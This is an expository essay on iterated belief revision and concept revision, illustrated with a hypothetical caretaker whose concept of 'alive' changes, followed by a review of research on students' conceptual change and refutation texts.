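| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If β implies α, then (*K* ∗ α) ∗ β = *K* ∗ β | More specific news makes the earlier news redundant. |
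| DP2 | If β implies ¬α, then (*K* ∗ α) ∗ β = *K* ∗ β | News that contradicts the earlier news cancels it. |
| DP3 | If α ∈ *K* ∗ β, then α ∈ (*K* ∗ α) ∗ β | If β alone would make the learner believe α, hearing α first does not prevent this. |
| DP4 | If ¬α ∉ *K* ∗ β, then ¬α ∉ (*K* ∗ α) ∗ β | If β alone would not make the learner reject α, hearing α first does not make it do so. |

The postulates are easier to picture as rules for ranking possible worlds by closeness. A belief is more entrenched the farther away the closest world in which it is false. When the caretaker learns *L*, it must keep the existing order within the group of worlds where the oak is living and within the group where it is lifeless. It can only shift one group relative to the other, and never in a way that makes a living oak less plausible. An observation-first caretaker therefore can't become a theory-first one merely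 by hearing that the oak is alive.

The four postulates leave open how far to slide the groups. Suppose the observation-first caretaker has accepted that the oak is alive and stands still. Then a gardener convinces it that if the oak is alive, it moves. If the caretaker had changed its ranking as little as possible after hearing the botanist, it would now decide that the oak is not alive. If it had instead put every world with a living oak ahead of every world with a lifeless one, it would decide that the oak is alive and moves. Both changes to the ranking satisfy all four postulates.

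The rule of changing the ranking as little as possible, usually called natural revision, made the learner in the last section's example forget that Fred was red. In Rott's other example, the rule instead makes a learner hold on to an old belief. The learner believes that Barney is French or Flemish, hears that he is not French, and then hears that he is not Flemish. It keeps the original belief and concludes that Barney is French, which contradicts the first report. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) excludes natural revision from the class of acceptable rules but uses it as the second step of a two-step procedure. Nayak proposes a different remedy, in which the new information is itself an entrenchment ordering. The caretaker would then receive the botanist's claim together with some indication of how firmly to hold it.

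DP2 is the most doubtful of the four. Suppose the botanist says that the oak and the elm are both alive, and then corrects herself about the oak. "The oak is not alive" contradicts the earlier news taken as a whole, so DP2 cancels all of it, and the caretaker goes back to believing that the elm is not alive either. This violates Parikh's relevance postulate, under which news about the oak should not change beliefs about the elm. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) prove that Darwiche and Pearl's approach is inconsistent with Parikh's in a strong sense. They say that Darwiche and Pearl's is still the dominant approach to repeated revision, and that AGM has no fully satisfactory approach to it.

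### Should a belief rank higher because a goal depends on it?

A belief can matter a great deal to a goal even when little evidence supports it. The caretaker has never tested its belief that whatever is alive moves, but it uses that belief every day to rule out stones, chairs and trees. Without it, anything that stands still might need protecting.

There is a reasonable case for letting this importance raise the belief's rank. A caretaker that dropped its main test for life after the first odd report would be of little use. Gärdenfors explains entrenchment partly by how much a belief matters "when planning future actions", so the ranking was meant to reflect importance to a goal, among other things. And if Doyle is right that the reasons for keeping beliefs are economic, it seems arbitrary to count the effort of acquiring a belief but not the harm of losing it.

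The objection is that ranking beliefs by importance is wishful thinking. If the theory ranks first, then simply because this makes its plans simpler, the caretaker concludes that the oak moves. The plans would also be bad, since in a flood the caretaker might leave the oak to get out of the water by itself. Much of a belief's usefulness depends on its being true, and a ranking by importance takes the truth for granted. The ranking would also make the caretaker slowest to learn about life, the subject on which its goal most depends.

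Doyle also points out that the revision that looks best by the learner's old preferences may not look best by its new ones, though he doesn't apply this to goals. He calls a revision ratified if it is rational by the new preferences. The caretaker values its test because the test picks out what it wants to protect. If it comes to care about plants, a test that excludes them is no longer worth keeping, so the ranking can't treat the importance of the belief as fixed.

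I think the objection wins where the question is whether the oak moves.

A belief's importance to the goal is a good reason to collect more evidence before deciding whether to give it up, and to act cautiously in the meantime, but it is not evidence about whether the belief is true. The caretaker can water the oak in case it is alive without believing that it is.

A natural reply is to keep two rankings. An epistemic ranking would order beliefs by how well they are supported, and would determine what the caretaker believes. An evaluative ranking would order the same beliefs by how much the goal depends on them, and would determine what the caretaker tries hardest to preserve in the goal. The caretaker could then accept its observation over its theory when the evidence favors the observation, and still care about things that move.

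This works as long as the rankings answer separate questions. If both have to bear on a single choice of belief state, Doyle has an impossibility theorem, adapted from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. When there are more than two options, no general method of combining partial rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of partial rankings.
- It follows a strict preference that no other ranking opposes.
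- It compares two options using only how the rankings compare those two.
- It does not let one ranking win every time.
- It compares two options whenever at least one of the rankings does.

Doyle describes resolving this with a fixed order of priority, in which a lower ranking counts only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. He finds this inflexible, but the inflexibility seems useful for beliefs about the world, because if evidence came first, importance could never outweigh it. Importance would still break ties, so convenience would lead a caretaker with evenly balanced evidence to believe that the oak moves. The caretaker would do better to suspend judgement and let importance guide only its actions.

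Keeping two rankings also requires the caretaker to distinguish its beliefs from its goal. In its evaluative ordering, it has to rank "protect what is alive" against "protect what moves", which it can do only if it has a separate concept for each. If it still means "moves by itself" when it says "alive", the two goals are the same.

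## Can rules for revising beliefs also revise concepts?

AGM's operations change which sentences a learner believes, but not the concepts in those sentences. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) that belief revision therefore cannot account for scientific revolutions, in which scientists also rearrange their concepts. Logicians have replied by building rules that change concepts directly.

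### Thagard's scale of conceptual change

Thagard pictures a conceptual system as a diagram, with four types of link between concepts and individual objects:

- A kind link puts one concept under a broader one, as in "a canary is a kind of bird".
- A part link joins a whole to its part, as in "a beak is part of a bird".
- A rule link states a general fact, such as "canaries are yellow".
- An instance link ties an object to a concept, as in "Tweety is a canary".

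The kind links form a tree, and so do the part links. These trees describe what the world contains, according to the system.

Thagard ranks nine degrees of conceptual change, from mildest to most radical. In *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022) merge two of them, adding weak rules and adding strong rules, because these rules differ only in how useful they are for solving problems. The examples below are theirs. Thagard designed the scale for science, and the last column applies it to goals.

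| Degree of change | Example | Effect on a goal attached to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an instance | That blob in the distance is a whale | Someone who protects whales has one more animal to protect |
| Adding a rule | Whales eat sardines | The goal is the same, but pursuing it may now involve protecting sardines |
| Adding a part | Whales have spleens | The goal covers the same whales, which have one more organ that can fail |
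| Adding a kind | A dolphin is a kind of whale | The goal extends to dolphins, whether or not anyone intended it to |
| Adding a concept | Scientists introduce "narwhal" | The old goal stands, and goals about narwhals in particular become possible |
| Collapsing kinds | Darwin stopped treating species and varieties as basically different | A goal to save every species, but no mere variety, loses its boundary |
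| Branch jumping | Darwin moved humans among the animals | A goal to protect humans covers the same people, but can't rest on their being a separate kind. A goal to protect animals now covers people too |
| Tree switching | Darwin classified living things by descent instead of form | The groups rest on a new principle, and the goal does not determine whether to follow it |

Thagard's ranking of conceptual changes is a poor guide to how much a change affects a goal. Adding a kind ranks in the middle, but it could commit someone who wants to protect whales to protecting dozens more species. Someone who wants to protect humans need not do anything differently when humans are reclassified as animals, even though that change ranks near the top.

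### The challenge to belief revision

Thagard claims that belief revision can model only the addition of instances and rules. These changes add one fact at a time and leave the trees of concepts as they were. More radical changes rearrange the trees, so many links change together. For example, if whales move from the fish to the mammals, orcas move with them, and people draw different conclusions on learning that something is a whale.

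Thagard accepts that ordinary logic can express everything in such a diagram, but he objects to the procedure. A defender of AGM could reply that the learner only needs a few extra sentences, such as "nothing is both a fish and a mammal", and a ranking that protects them. On learning that whales are mammals, the learner would then drop the belief that whales are fish. This works for a single move, but the postulates give those sentences no special protection. A learner could satisfy every postulate and still destroy the tree by deciding that some animals are both fish and mammals.

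### Revising a diagram

Bozdag and De Benedetto agree that revising sentences isn't enough. They apply the method logicians use for belief bases to diagrams like Thagard's.

Their conceptual structure is a list ⟨*C*, *O*, *K*, *P*, *R*, *I*⟩. *C* is a finite set of concepts and *O* a finite set of objects. The other four sets contain the kind, part, rule and instance links as ordered pairs, so ⟨orca, whale⟩ in *K* means that an orca is a kind of whale. A structure can be a muddle. A conceptual hierarchy is a structure that meets the following conditions, which do the job that logical consistency does in AGM:

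- Kind links are transitive. If orcas are whales and whales are mammals, *K* also contains ⟨orca, mammal⟩.
- If there are any kind links, one concept stands above all the others that they connect.
- Branches never rejoin higher up. If orcas are a kind of *y* and also a kind of *z*, then *y* is a kind of *z* or *z* is a kind of *y*.
- Part links meet the same three conditions.
- Rules pass down the tree. If mammals breathe air, so do whales.
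- Instances pass up the tree. If Bob is an orca, he is also a whale. He can't belong to two concepts unless one is a kind of the other.

These conditions are strict. A hierarchy that contains the rule "birds fly" and puts penguins under birds must also contain the rule "penguins fly".

To revise a structure *H* by new information *A*, which must itself be a structure, the learner does the following.

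1. It expands *H* to *H* ⊕ *A* by pooling all the concepts, objects and links, then adding any links that transitivity and inheritance require.
2. It finds every maximal hierarchy inside *H* ⊕ *A*. A maximal hierarchy would stop being a hierarchy if it took in any more of *H* ⊕ *A*.
3. It ranks the hierarchies that contain all of *A* above those that do not, and otherwise keeps its earlier preferences among them.
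4. It keeps what the top-ranked hierarchies have in common. If the overlap is not a hierarchy, it returns to step 2 and looks for maximal hierarchies inside the overlap.

Bozdag and De Benedetto's main example reverses biology's reclassification of whales from fish to mammals. The hierarchy *H* puts humans and whales under mammals, and orcas under whales. The new information *A* says that orcas are fish and that Bob is an orca. Expanding *H* by *A* makes Bob a fish, a whale and a mammal. The result is not a hierarchy, because orcas are now on two branches and no concept is above both fish and mammals.

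Only one maximal hierarchy contains all of *A*. In it, orcas are fish, so Bob, an orca, is a fish too. Humans, whales and mammals are missing because a hierarchy can have only one top, even though the news about orcas did not contradict the belief that humans are mammals. Bozdag and De Benedetto compare this to the knowledge that scientists lose in revolutions. They also mention a milder version that allows more than one top and so keeps humans and whales as mammals in a separate tree. The losses depend on what the learner knew beforehand. If *H* had included "animal" above both fish and mammals, only the orcas would have moved.

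Step 4 can also discard too much. Suppose a muddled structure puts *a* and *b* under both *X* and *Y*, and also makes *X* and *Y* kinds of each other. The learner can repair it by making *X* a kind of *Y* or the reverse. If it prefers neither repair, it keeps only what the two share, which isn't a hierarchy. After another round it has no kind links left, a loss similar to that in full meet contraction.

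### Which AGM postulates survive?

Bozdag and De Benedetto translate most of AGM's basic postulates into conditions on diagrams.

| AGM condition | Counterpart for concepts | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure and consistency | Revision always produces a hierarchy | Yes, even if the new information is a muddle |
| Success | The result contains the new information | Yes, if the new information is itself a hierarchy |
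| Inclusion | The result contains nothing that expansion would not | Yes |
| Vacuity | If expansion produces a hierarchy, revision produces the same one | Yes |
| Recovery | Removing a link and putting it back restores the original structure | No |
| Levi identity | Revision equals contraction followed by expansion | No |

The system has no counterpart to extensionality because it lacks an account of when two structures are equivalent. It also has no counterpart to the two supplementary postulates, because it has no equivalent of "and".

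Recovery fails in a simple case. A learner believes that Bob is an orca, that orcas are mammals, and that Bob is therefore a mammal. It then gives up the link between orcas and mammals. Bob now belongs to two unconnected concepts, so the learner must drop one of his instance links, and it prefers to keep "Bob is a mammal". Restoring the link between orcas and mammals does not make Bob an orca again. The argument against the Levi identity is informal, because the system can't express the negation of a structure. If a learner first removes everything that conflicts with "orcas are mammals", it may lose useful rules about fish, and expansion will not restore them.

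These failures do little damage to the proposal, because many belief revision theorists already reject recovery. A more serious limitation is that the system, like AGM, depends on a ranking it does not supply, in this case the learner's preferences among hierarchies. Bozdag and De Benedetto list several possible sources for these preferences, including empirical support, simplicity and loyalty to the core of a theory, but deliberately do not choose among them. They do give new information priority, and they note that Thagard wants to abandon minimal change in science.

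### Eight degrees out of nine

With these operations, Bozdag and De Benedetto can model every degree on Thagard's scale except tree switching. To add an instance, rule, part, kind or concept, the learner revises by a structure that contains it. To collapse kinds, it contracts by the links from a concept's subkinds up to that concept. Branch jumping takes a contraction and then a revision. For instance, to move whales from the fish to the mammals, the learner cuts the links that put whales and orcas under fish, then adds links that put whales under mammals and orcas under whales, without changing the concepts themselves.

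This partly supports Thagard's point, because it shows that a method like AGM's can make radical changes only when it operates on something other than sentences. In a later dissertation, *Belief Revision Based on Information States*, Bozdağ (2025) suggests that combining the two levels could lead to a single theory of learning.

Tree switching doesn't fit because it changes what the links mean, and the formal structure records only which links exist. Before Darwin, a kind link between two groups of animals stood for similarity of form, but afterwards it stood for shared descent. A pair such as ⟨whale, mammal⟩ is the same in both systems. Bozdag and De Benedetto say that modelling the switch would be like changing the meaning of logical consequence within belief revision. They expect that extensions of their system could do it, and add that, by Thagard's own account, many revolutions do not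 involve a tree switch.

### Losing the words for an old goal

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called two theories incommensurable when they lack a common language. In *Conceptual Learning and Local Incommensurability*, Strößner (2021) makes this idea precise using dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how learning changes what someone knows or believes.

The model contains a set of possible objects, including far-fetched ones such as flying wolves. An interpretation assigns each word the objects it applies to, and a ranking orders the objects by plausibility. "Living things move" is true by definition if every possible living thing moves, and merely a belief if only the most plausible ones do. A learner can change the interpretation, so the caretaker can give up even a sentence that was true by definition, which AGM does not allow.

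Strößner defines two basic changes to a word's meaning. Inclusion adds objects, as when zoologists started counting whales and dolphins as mammals. Exclusion removes them, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Two interpretations of the same words are incommensurable if a speaker can tell some pair of possible objects apart under one of them but not under the other.

Strößner's illustration has two words and four abstract objects. It matches the caretaker's situation exactly if the objects are an animal, a self-moving machine, a plant and a stone. Suppose the caretaker has only the words "alive" and "metabolises", and takes "alive" to mean "moves by itself".

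| Change to "alive" | What "alive" now covers | What the caretaker can no longer tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | Animals, machines | Nothing |
| Include whatever metabolises | Animals, machines, plants | Animals from plants |
| Exclude whatever does not metabolise | Animals | Machines from stones |
| Make both changes | Animals, plants | Animals from plants, and machines from stones |

After both changes, "alive" means "metabolises", as the biology lesson suggested. But the caretaker now has two words for one property and none for self-movement. It can't ask whether it should go on protecting machines, because any description it can give of a machine also fits a stone.

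Strößner had earlier argued that such changes are far from causing incommensurability, since the old language can express everything the new one can. The 2021 paper points out that the new language cannot express everything the old one can, so incommensurability can still occur in one direction.

As a simple precaution before changing "alive", the caretaker can define a new word, "self-moving", to mean whatever "alive" means now. Strößner shows that a definition of this kind never removes any of a learner's distinctions, and that the two words can later take on different meanings. For example, someone who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried adult male" can later exclude Catholic priests from the bachelors. The caretaker would then have the separate concepts it needs to compare "protect what is alive" with "protect what moves".

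Definitions cannot add distinctions either. A caretaker that knew only "moves by itself" would have to learn "metabolises" from an example. In Strößner's logic, it would pick a prototype and group it with every object that is as similar to the prototype as the prototype is to itself.

The history of the word "fish" suggests that facts alone do not force a change of concept. Aristotle knew that whales have blowholes instead of gills and bear live young, but still called them fish. Linnaeus counted them as fish in 1735 and as mammals in 1758. Strößner attributes the difference largely to the rules of classification, because Linnaeus wanted groups that did not overlap, whereas Aristotle was mainly recording which features go together. By contrast, the platypus, which has hair and lays eggs, refuted Aristotle's claim that all hairy animals bear live young, and nobody had to change what "hair"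 meant.

### Redrawing a definition as little as possible

Another approach starts from particular cases and changes a definition as little as possible to fit them. In *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts*, Ozaki and Ribeiro (2026) study this for description logics, which are formal languages for defining concepts. They distinguish three operations. Eviction makes a definition exclude some cases, reception makes it admit some, and revision does both at once.

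In one of their examples, a zoo visitor defines a platypus as a mammal that lays eggs. She sees one eat an insect, rules out herbivorous platypuses, and adds "not a herbivore" to the definition. In another, she thinks all marsupials are koalas or kangaroos. Then she reads on a sign that Tasmanian devils are marsupials too, and adds them to the list.

Ozaki and Ribeiro show that performing a revision as an eviction followed by a reception does not always work. Their example is abstract, but it can be restated with families. Suppose a concept covers everyone who has a child, and the language has "and" and "some" but no "or" or "not". The learner wants to keep a woman whose only child is a childless doctor, and to exclude a doctor who has a child and a grandchild, neither of whom is a doctor. One minimal way to exclude the doctor is to require a great-grandchild, but this also excludes the woman.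 The smallest change that readmits her is to return to "has a child", which readmits the doctor. If the learner considered both demands together, it could choose "has a child who is a doctor".

The order of revisions can matter for the caretaker even when either order leads to the same final definition. Suppose it has the same limited language and the words "moves" and "metabolises", and wants to admit plants to "alive" and exclude machines. If it excludes machines first, "alive" becomes "moves and metabolises", and then "metabolises" when it admits plants. If it admits plants first, the only definition that covers both plants and everything that moves covers everything, so the caretaker protects stones until it excludes machines.

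Sometimes there is no smallest change that makes a concept cover a new case. Suppose a concept covers nothing, and a learner wants it to cover someone with an endless line of descendants, using a language that can express only that the line lasts at least some number of generations. "At least ten" covers this person, but "at least eleven" does too and covers fewer others, and every higher number gives a still narrower definition. Ozaki and Ribeiro prove that in this language a closest definition always exists when a learner removes cases, but not always when it adds them. In a richer language that includes "not", a closest definition may not exist for either operation. It does exist for both if the vocabulary is finite and the learner deals with finitely many cases, each finite and shaped like a tree.

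The caretaker has few kinds and few words, so it easily meets these restrictions and can find a closest definition. But it must first specify which cases to add and which to remove, such as adding the oak and removing the vacuum cleaner, and this is the decision it needed the theory to help with.

### Is the caretaker switching trees?

The caretaker's shift from movement to metabolism looks at first like two branch jumps. Suppose its old tree has "thing" at the top and "living" and "lifeless" below. Bozdag and De Benedetto's method can revise this tree by adding links that put oaks under "living" and robot vacuum cleaners under "lifeless". It removes the old links for both and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

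However, this moves only the kinds that someone has listed. If the caretaker filed mushrooms under "lifeless", they stay there. A learner that understood metabolism would move them without being told, because it would have a new principle for sorting things. That new principle makes the shift closest to tree switching, though on a much smaller scale than Darwin's.

The two jumps also determine what the goal means without anyone having considered it. If the caretaker assigns a utility of 1 to whatever falls under "living", the oak's utility rises from 0 to 1 and the vacuum cleaner's falls from 1 to 0. These utilities change only because the goal is attached to the label "living". If it had been attached to movement, the old sorting principle, neither would have changed.

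Separate concepts for "self-moving" and "metabolising" help the caretaker state the choice between them but don't help it choose. Dogs belong to both, and neither concept is a kind of the other, so a conceptual hierarchy can't put dogs under both. The caretaker has to sort by one property and record the other as a rule, such as "dogs move by themselves". The formal system leaves its user to choose which property organises the hierarchy.

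Strößner's logic has a similar gap. If the caretaker already has the word "metabolises", inclusion and exclusion will extend "alive" to all metabolising things, including mushrooms. But learning that word from a prototype requires a ranking of which things are similar, and Strößner concedes that a change in the criteria of similarity, like the one evolutionary theory brought, may be too drastic for the model. A caretaker that judges similarity by movement thinks a beetle is more like a vacuum cleaner than like an oak, and the logic has no rule for replacing that judgement with a biologist's.

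## Do students replace misconceptions all at once or piece by piece?

Strößner's logic has no rule for replacing one judgement of similarity with another, but children make such a replacement when they come to see plants as living things. According to *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023), they do so before they start school, once they learn that plants grow, need water and can die. The caretaker has to make much the same change.

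Education researchers mostly study conceptual change through misconceptions, which are students' prior ideas that conflict with the scientific account and produce systematic errors. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues cite a review of 245 articles that found 86 models of conceptual change, some only slightly different. Four accounts cover most of the disagreement.

### Four accounts

*Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) compares students to scientists during a scientific revolution. A student gives up an idea only after becoming dissatisfied with it, usually because it fails to explain something. The student must then understand the replacement (it is intelligible), find it believable (plausible) and see that it leads to new ideas the old one did not (fruitful). Posner and colleagues expected most students to adjust gradually, with false starts, although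 people often read the paper as a theory of sudden replacement. They explain the conditions under which students change their minds more clearly than the mental process involved.

The psychologist Stella Vosniadou thinks children begin with a framework theory, a coherent set of assumptions from everyday experience, such as that the ground is flat and that things fall unless something holds them up. A child who hears that the earth is round keeps these assumptions and interprets the new information to fit them. The result is a hybrid that Vosniadou calls a synthetic model, and the child may go through several before reaching the scientific one.

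According to the psychologist Michelene Chi, the most stubborn misconceptions come from putting a concept in the wrong basic category. Students tend to think of heat or electric current as a substance that can be stored and used up, while physicists think of both as processes that arise from the interactions of many small particles. Learning more facts about heat doesn't help a student who interprets them all as facts about a substance. The student needs a category shift, which resembles Thagard's branch jumping, but must first have the right category to move the concept into.

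The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts that students have a theory to replace. He thinks they have many small, loosely connected pieces of knowledge, each of which comes to mind in some situations and not in others. One such piece, "closer means stronger", works well for campfires but misleads students who explain summer by saying that the earth is nearer the sun. Learning physics mostly means reorganising the pieces so that each comes to mind where it applies. The student can keep "closer means stronger" but has to stop using it to explain the seasons.

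| Account | What the student starts with | What should happen to answers on different problems |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and colleagues | An idea that has worked well enough | They change little until the student is dissatisfied, then shift towards the new idea |
| Vosniadou | A coherent framework | They fit together at each stage, even when they are wrong |
| Chi | A concept in the wrong category | They share the marks of the wrong category until the student learns the right one |
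| diSessa | Many small pieces | They vary with the details of the problem and become consistent one context at a time |

Whether students' ideas are coherent is a separate question from how fast they change. Vosniadou's students have coherent ideas that change slowly. Most of the experiments below test coherence, which is easier to measure.

### The shape of the earth

Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental Models of the Earth*, interviewed 60 children in Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades. They asked them to draw the earth and to answer questions such as where someone would end up after walking in a straight line for many days. Many children who said the earth was round also thought it had an edge.

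Vosniadou and Brewer found a pattern in these seemingly muddled answers. Some children believed in a dual earth, with a flat one to live on and a round one in the sky. Others believed the earth was a hollow sphere with people living on flat ground inside it, which allows it to be round without anyone falling off. The researchers worked out how a child with each model would answer and compared this with what the children had said.

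| Model of the earth | First grade | Third grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Flattened sphere | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dual earth | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat disc or rectangle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No consistent model | 7 | 2 | 2 |

They could assign 49 of the 60 children to a single model, and 24 of those had one of the three hybrids. This is what Vosniadou's account predicts. But each grade contained different children, so the study didn't show any one child moving from model to model.

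A later experiment casts doubt on whether children held the hybrid models. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2007), in *Adults' Representations of the Earth*, gave 350 adults the same kind of drawing task. Fewer than half of the adults' pictures were scientifically correct, and 15 per cent matched pictures that researchers had taken as signs of a naive model in children. The adults did not believe they lived inside a hollow ball, but they found the questions confusing, because a request to draw the earth with people on it can mean drawing a planet or a landscape. Some of the children were probably confused too, so the table may overstate how many had a hybrid model.

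### The meaning of "force"

The dispute over whether students' ideas are coherent or fragmented is clearest for the word "force". In *The Changing Meanings of Force*, Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) showed 105 Greek children, from kindergarten to ninth grade, drawings of stones of different sizes, some at rest and others falling or thrown. The children said whether there was a force on each stone and compared pairs of stones. The researchers could assign 93 of the children (88.6 per cent) to one of seven consistent meanings of force. Younger children tended to think of force as something inside big or heavy objects. Older ones thought that objects acquire it by moving, and still older ones included pushes, pulls and gravity.

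DiSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus Fragmentation in the Development of the Concept of Force*, repeated part of this study with 30 American students and added questions about other situations. They did not find the same consistency, as a student might use one idea of force for a resting stone and another for a thrown one. The seven meanings described few students well.

Language could explain some of the difference, because the everyday Greek word for "force" also means "strength". The two teams also scored answers differently. Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh (2011) examined both explanations in *Comparison of Students' Knowledge Structure Coherence and Understanding of Force*, using interviews with 201 students in five countries. Consistency varied somewhat between countries, but the overall results were closer to diSessa's.

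This evidence favours the view that students' understanding of force is made up of fragments, though less decisively than it may seem. The result depends on how many exceptions a researcher allows before calling a student inconsistent, and on how many situations the questions cover. With few questions and seven possible meanings of force, a researcher can fairly easily find one that fits a student's answers. With enough questions, most physics teachers would probably make at least one mistake. Force may also be unusual, since children experience pushes and falls all day but learn about the shape of the earth almost entirely from other people.

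### Teaching the category first

If Chi is right that students fail to understand electric current because they lack the right category, then teaching them the category should help, even if the lesson never mentions electricity.

Slotta and Chi (2006) tested this in *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training*, with 24 undergraduates who had little background in physics. Half of them worked through a computer module on emergent processes, in which a large-scale pattern arises from many small interactions, as when a gas spreads through a room. The other half did a computer task that did not cover emergent processes. Both groups then studied the same text on electricity. Afterwards, the first group solved more of the conceptual problems and treated current less like a substance in their explanations.

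The result supports Chi, but the sample was small, and the spreading gas may have helped only because it is a good analogy for current. DiSessa could say that the module gave students a useful new piece and practice in applying it. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone moved a concept out of its old category. Physicists seem to use both categories. Gupta, Hammer and Redish point out in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics* (2010) that experts often talk about heat as if it were a substance when that is convenient, and switch to the other category when it isn't. If they are right, expertise involves knowing when each category is useful, and a complete shift is neither necessary nor desirable.

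### How well does teaching for conceptual change work?

Each account has inspired its own style of teaching. Teachers use cognitive conflict, which owes most to Posner and colleagues, to show students evidence that their idea is wrong. In cognitive bridging, they start from something students already get right and extend it in small steps. For example, students who deny that a table pushes up on a book may accept that a spring pushes back on a hand, then that a bendy plank pushes up on a book, and finally that the table does too. The third style, category-shift teaching, follows Chi's account.

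*Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* (Pacaci et al., 2024) pooled 218 studies with 18,051 students. The overall effect was a Hedges' *g* of 1.10, which means that students taught with these strategies scored on average 1.10 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, after a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught with these strategies scored higher than about 86 per cent of the comparison group.

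Other meta-analyses cover refutation texts, a simpler method related to cognitive conflict. A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) gathered 76 studies with 10,265 participants.

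| Method | Source | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive conflict | Pacaci and colleagues | 1.10 |
| Cognitive bridging | Pacaci and colleagues | 1.06 |
| Category shift | Pacaci and colleagues | 0.88 |
| Refutation text | Schroeder and Kucera | 0.41 |
| Refutation text, accurate beliefs | Danielson and colleagues | 0.37 |

The size of an effect depends on what the comparison group did, so these results don't show that refutation texts work less than half as well as the other methods. Both refutation-text analyses required the comparison group to read a text with the same scientific content, so they measure what refutation adds when everyone receives the correct information. The biology studies that Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues pooled compared special lessons with traditional teaching that didn't address misleading prior ideas. A large effect is easier to get from that comparison, since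 the two groups may also have had different materials, activities or amounts of discussion. The biology studies did show large effects, and refutation texts were the most effective single method in them.

In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller (2025) had 95 undergraduates read about six misconceptions in basic science. Each student read refutation texts for three of the misconceptions and nearly identical texts without the refutation for the other three.

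| Share endorsing the misconception | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Same text without the refutation | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Refutation clearly helped, but most of the improvement also occurred without it. A study that compared the refutation text with no text at all would have reported a much larger effect.

Publication bias is another reason to be careful with the largest effects. Small studies tend to be published only if their results are striking, and Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found that sample size and publication bias strongly influenced the effects in biology. The refutation-text results look more reliable. Schroeder and Kucera used a method that estimates which studies are missing and fills them in, which added ten studies and lowered their effect from 0.41 to 0.28, although another test found no significant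 sign of bias. Danielson and colleagues searched for unpublished work, which supplied 18 of their 71 articles, and found little evidence of bias.

Results also vary widely around the average. Schroeder and Kucera estimate that about 61 per cent of the variation among their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. For accurate beliefs, Danielson and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.53 to 1.26, the range in which they would expect a new study's effect to fall. They examined 26 possible explanations, including the students' age, the subject and the delay before testing, and none accounted for the differences. A teacher who tries a refutation text can expect it to help, but it might do nothing or even some harm.

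None of the 26 factors was whether the misconception stood alone or supported a larger body of ideas, although the four accounts would predict a difference between these cases. Danielson and colleagues note that single propositions change reliably, whereas most researchers expect deeply embedded concepts to need longer and more interactive teaching. Someone can learn that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility without changing their ideas about viruses or fertility. Schroeder and Kucera illustrate refutation with a text about the peregrine falcon, which many people wrongly believe is still on the US list of endangered and threatened species. A reader who accepts the correction learns something about falcons but keeps the same concept of a falcon.

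### Why similar effects do not identify a mechanism

Pacaci and colleagues found similar effects for the three strategies they compared, but the estimate for category-shift teaching is imprecise. Only nine studies tested it, and the interval around its effect runs from 0.50 to 1.26, which includes the averages for both of the other strategies. Category-shift teaching could be much worse than cognitive conflict or slightly better, so the similar effects don't show that all three theories are right or that none of them matters.

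More studies would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't necessarily show how refutation texts work. Posner and colleagues would say that these texts make readers dissatisfied with their old idea. The Knowledge Revision Components framework holds that memory never erases the old idea. On this view, the text brings the old and new ideas to mind together, and the new one draws more attention. DiSessa could say that readers learn which of their existing ideas fits the situation. All three accounts predict that refutation helps, so finding that it does is not evidence for one over the others.

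Real lessons also mix the theories. In the biology research, many interventions combined Posner's account with Vosniadou's or Chi's, and 19 of the 96 studies used no theory of conceptual change. Teachers also choose strategies to suit the topic, so any comparison of strategies partly compares topics too. A well-planned new lesson might work better than the usual one regardless of the theory behind it.

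The tests used in these studies also make the question harder to answer. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues distinguish enrichment, in which students add facts to what they know, from restructuring, in which they reorganise it. They found that many biology studies measured only enrichment. Even specialists find the distinction hard to apply. Two who independently classified a sample of the studies at first agreed only 68.5 per cent of the time.

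Even a good test of restructuring usually records students' final answers but not how their beliefs changed. When endorsement of a misconception falls from 61 to 21 per cent, two-thirds of the believers may have dropped the idea completely while the rest kept it, or nearly everyone may have become somewhat less sure, and many switched from "true" to "false". A class average would also rise smoothly over a term if each student changed suddenly but on a different day.

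Mason and Geller asked readers how surprising and how confusing they found each text. Each extra point on a five-point surprise scale was associated with nearly three times the odds of giving up the misconception immediately, and almost twice the odds two weeks later. Confusion ratings did not predict whether readers gave it up. This fits Posner's idea that a clash with expectations starts the change, although people may also report more surprise because they have understood the correction.

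*Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* describes three experiments on whether people use what they learned from a refutation when they read a different text. When they read the new text soon afterwards, the old misconception interfered less with their reading. After a longer gap, they could no longer transfer the revised knowledge. Someone who had completely replaced the old idea should have been able to use the new one in both cases. Forgetting could also explain this result, but the revision looks more like a local change than a complete replacement.

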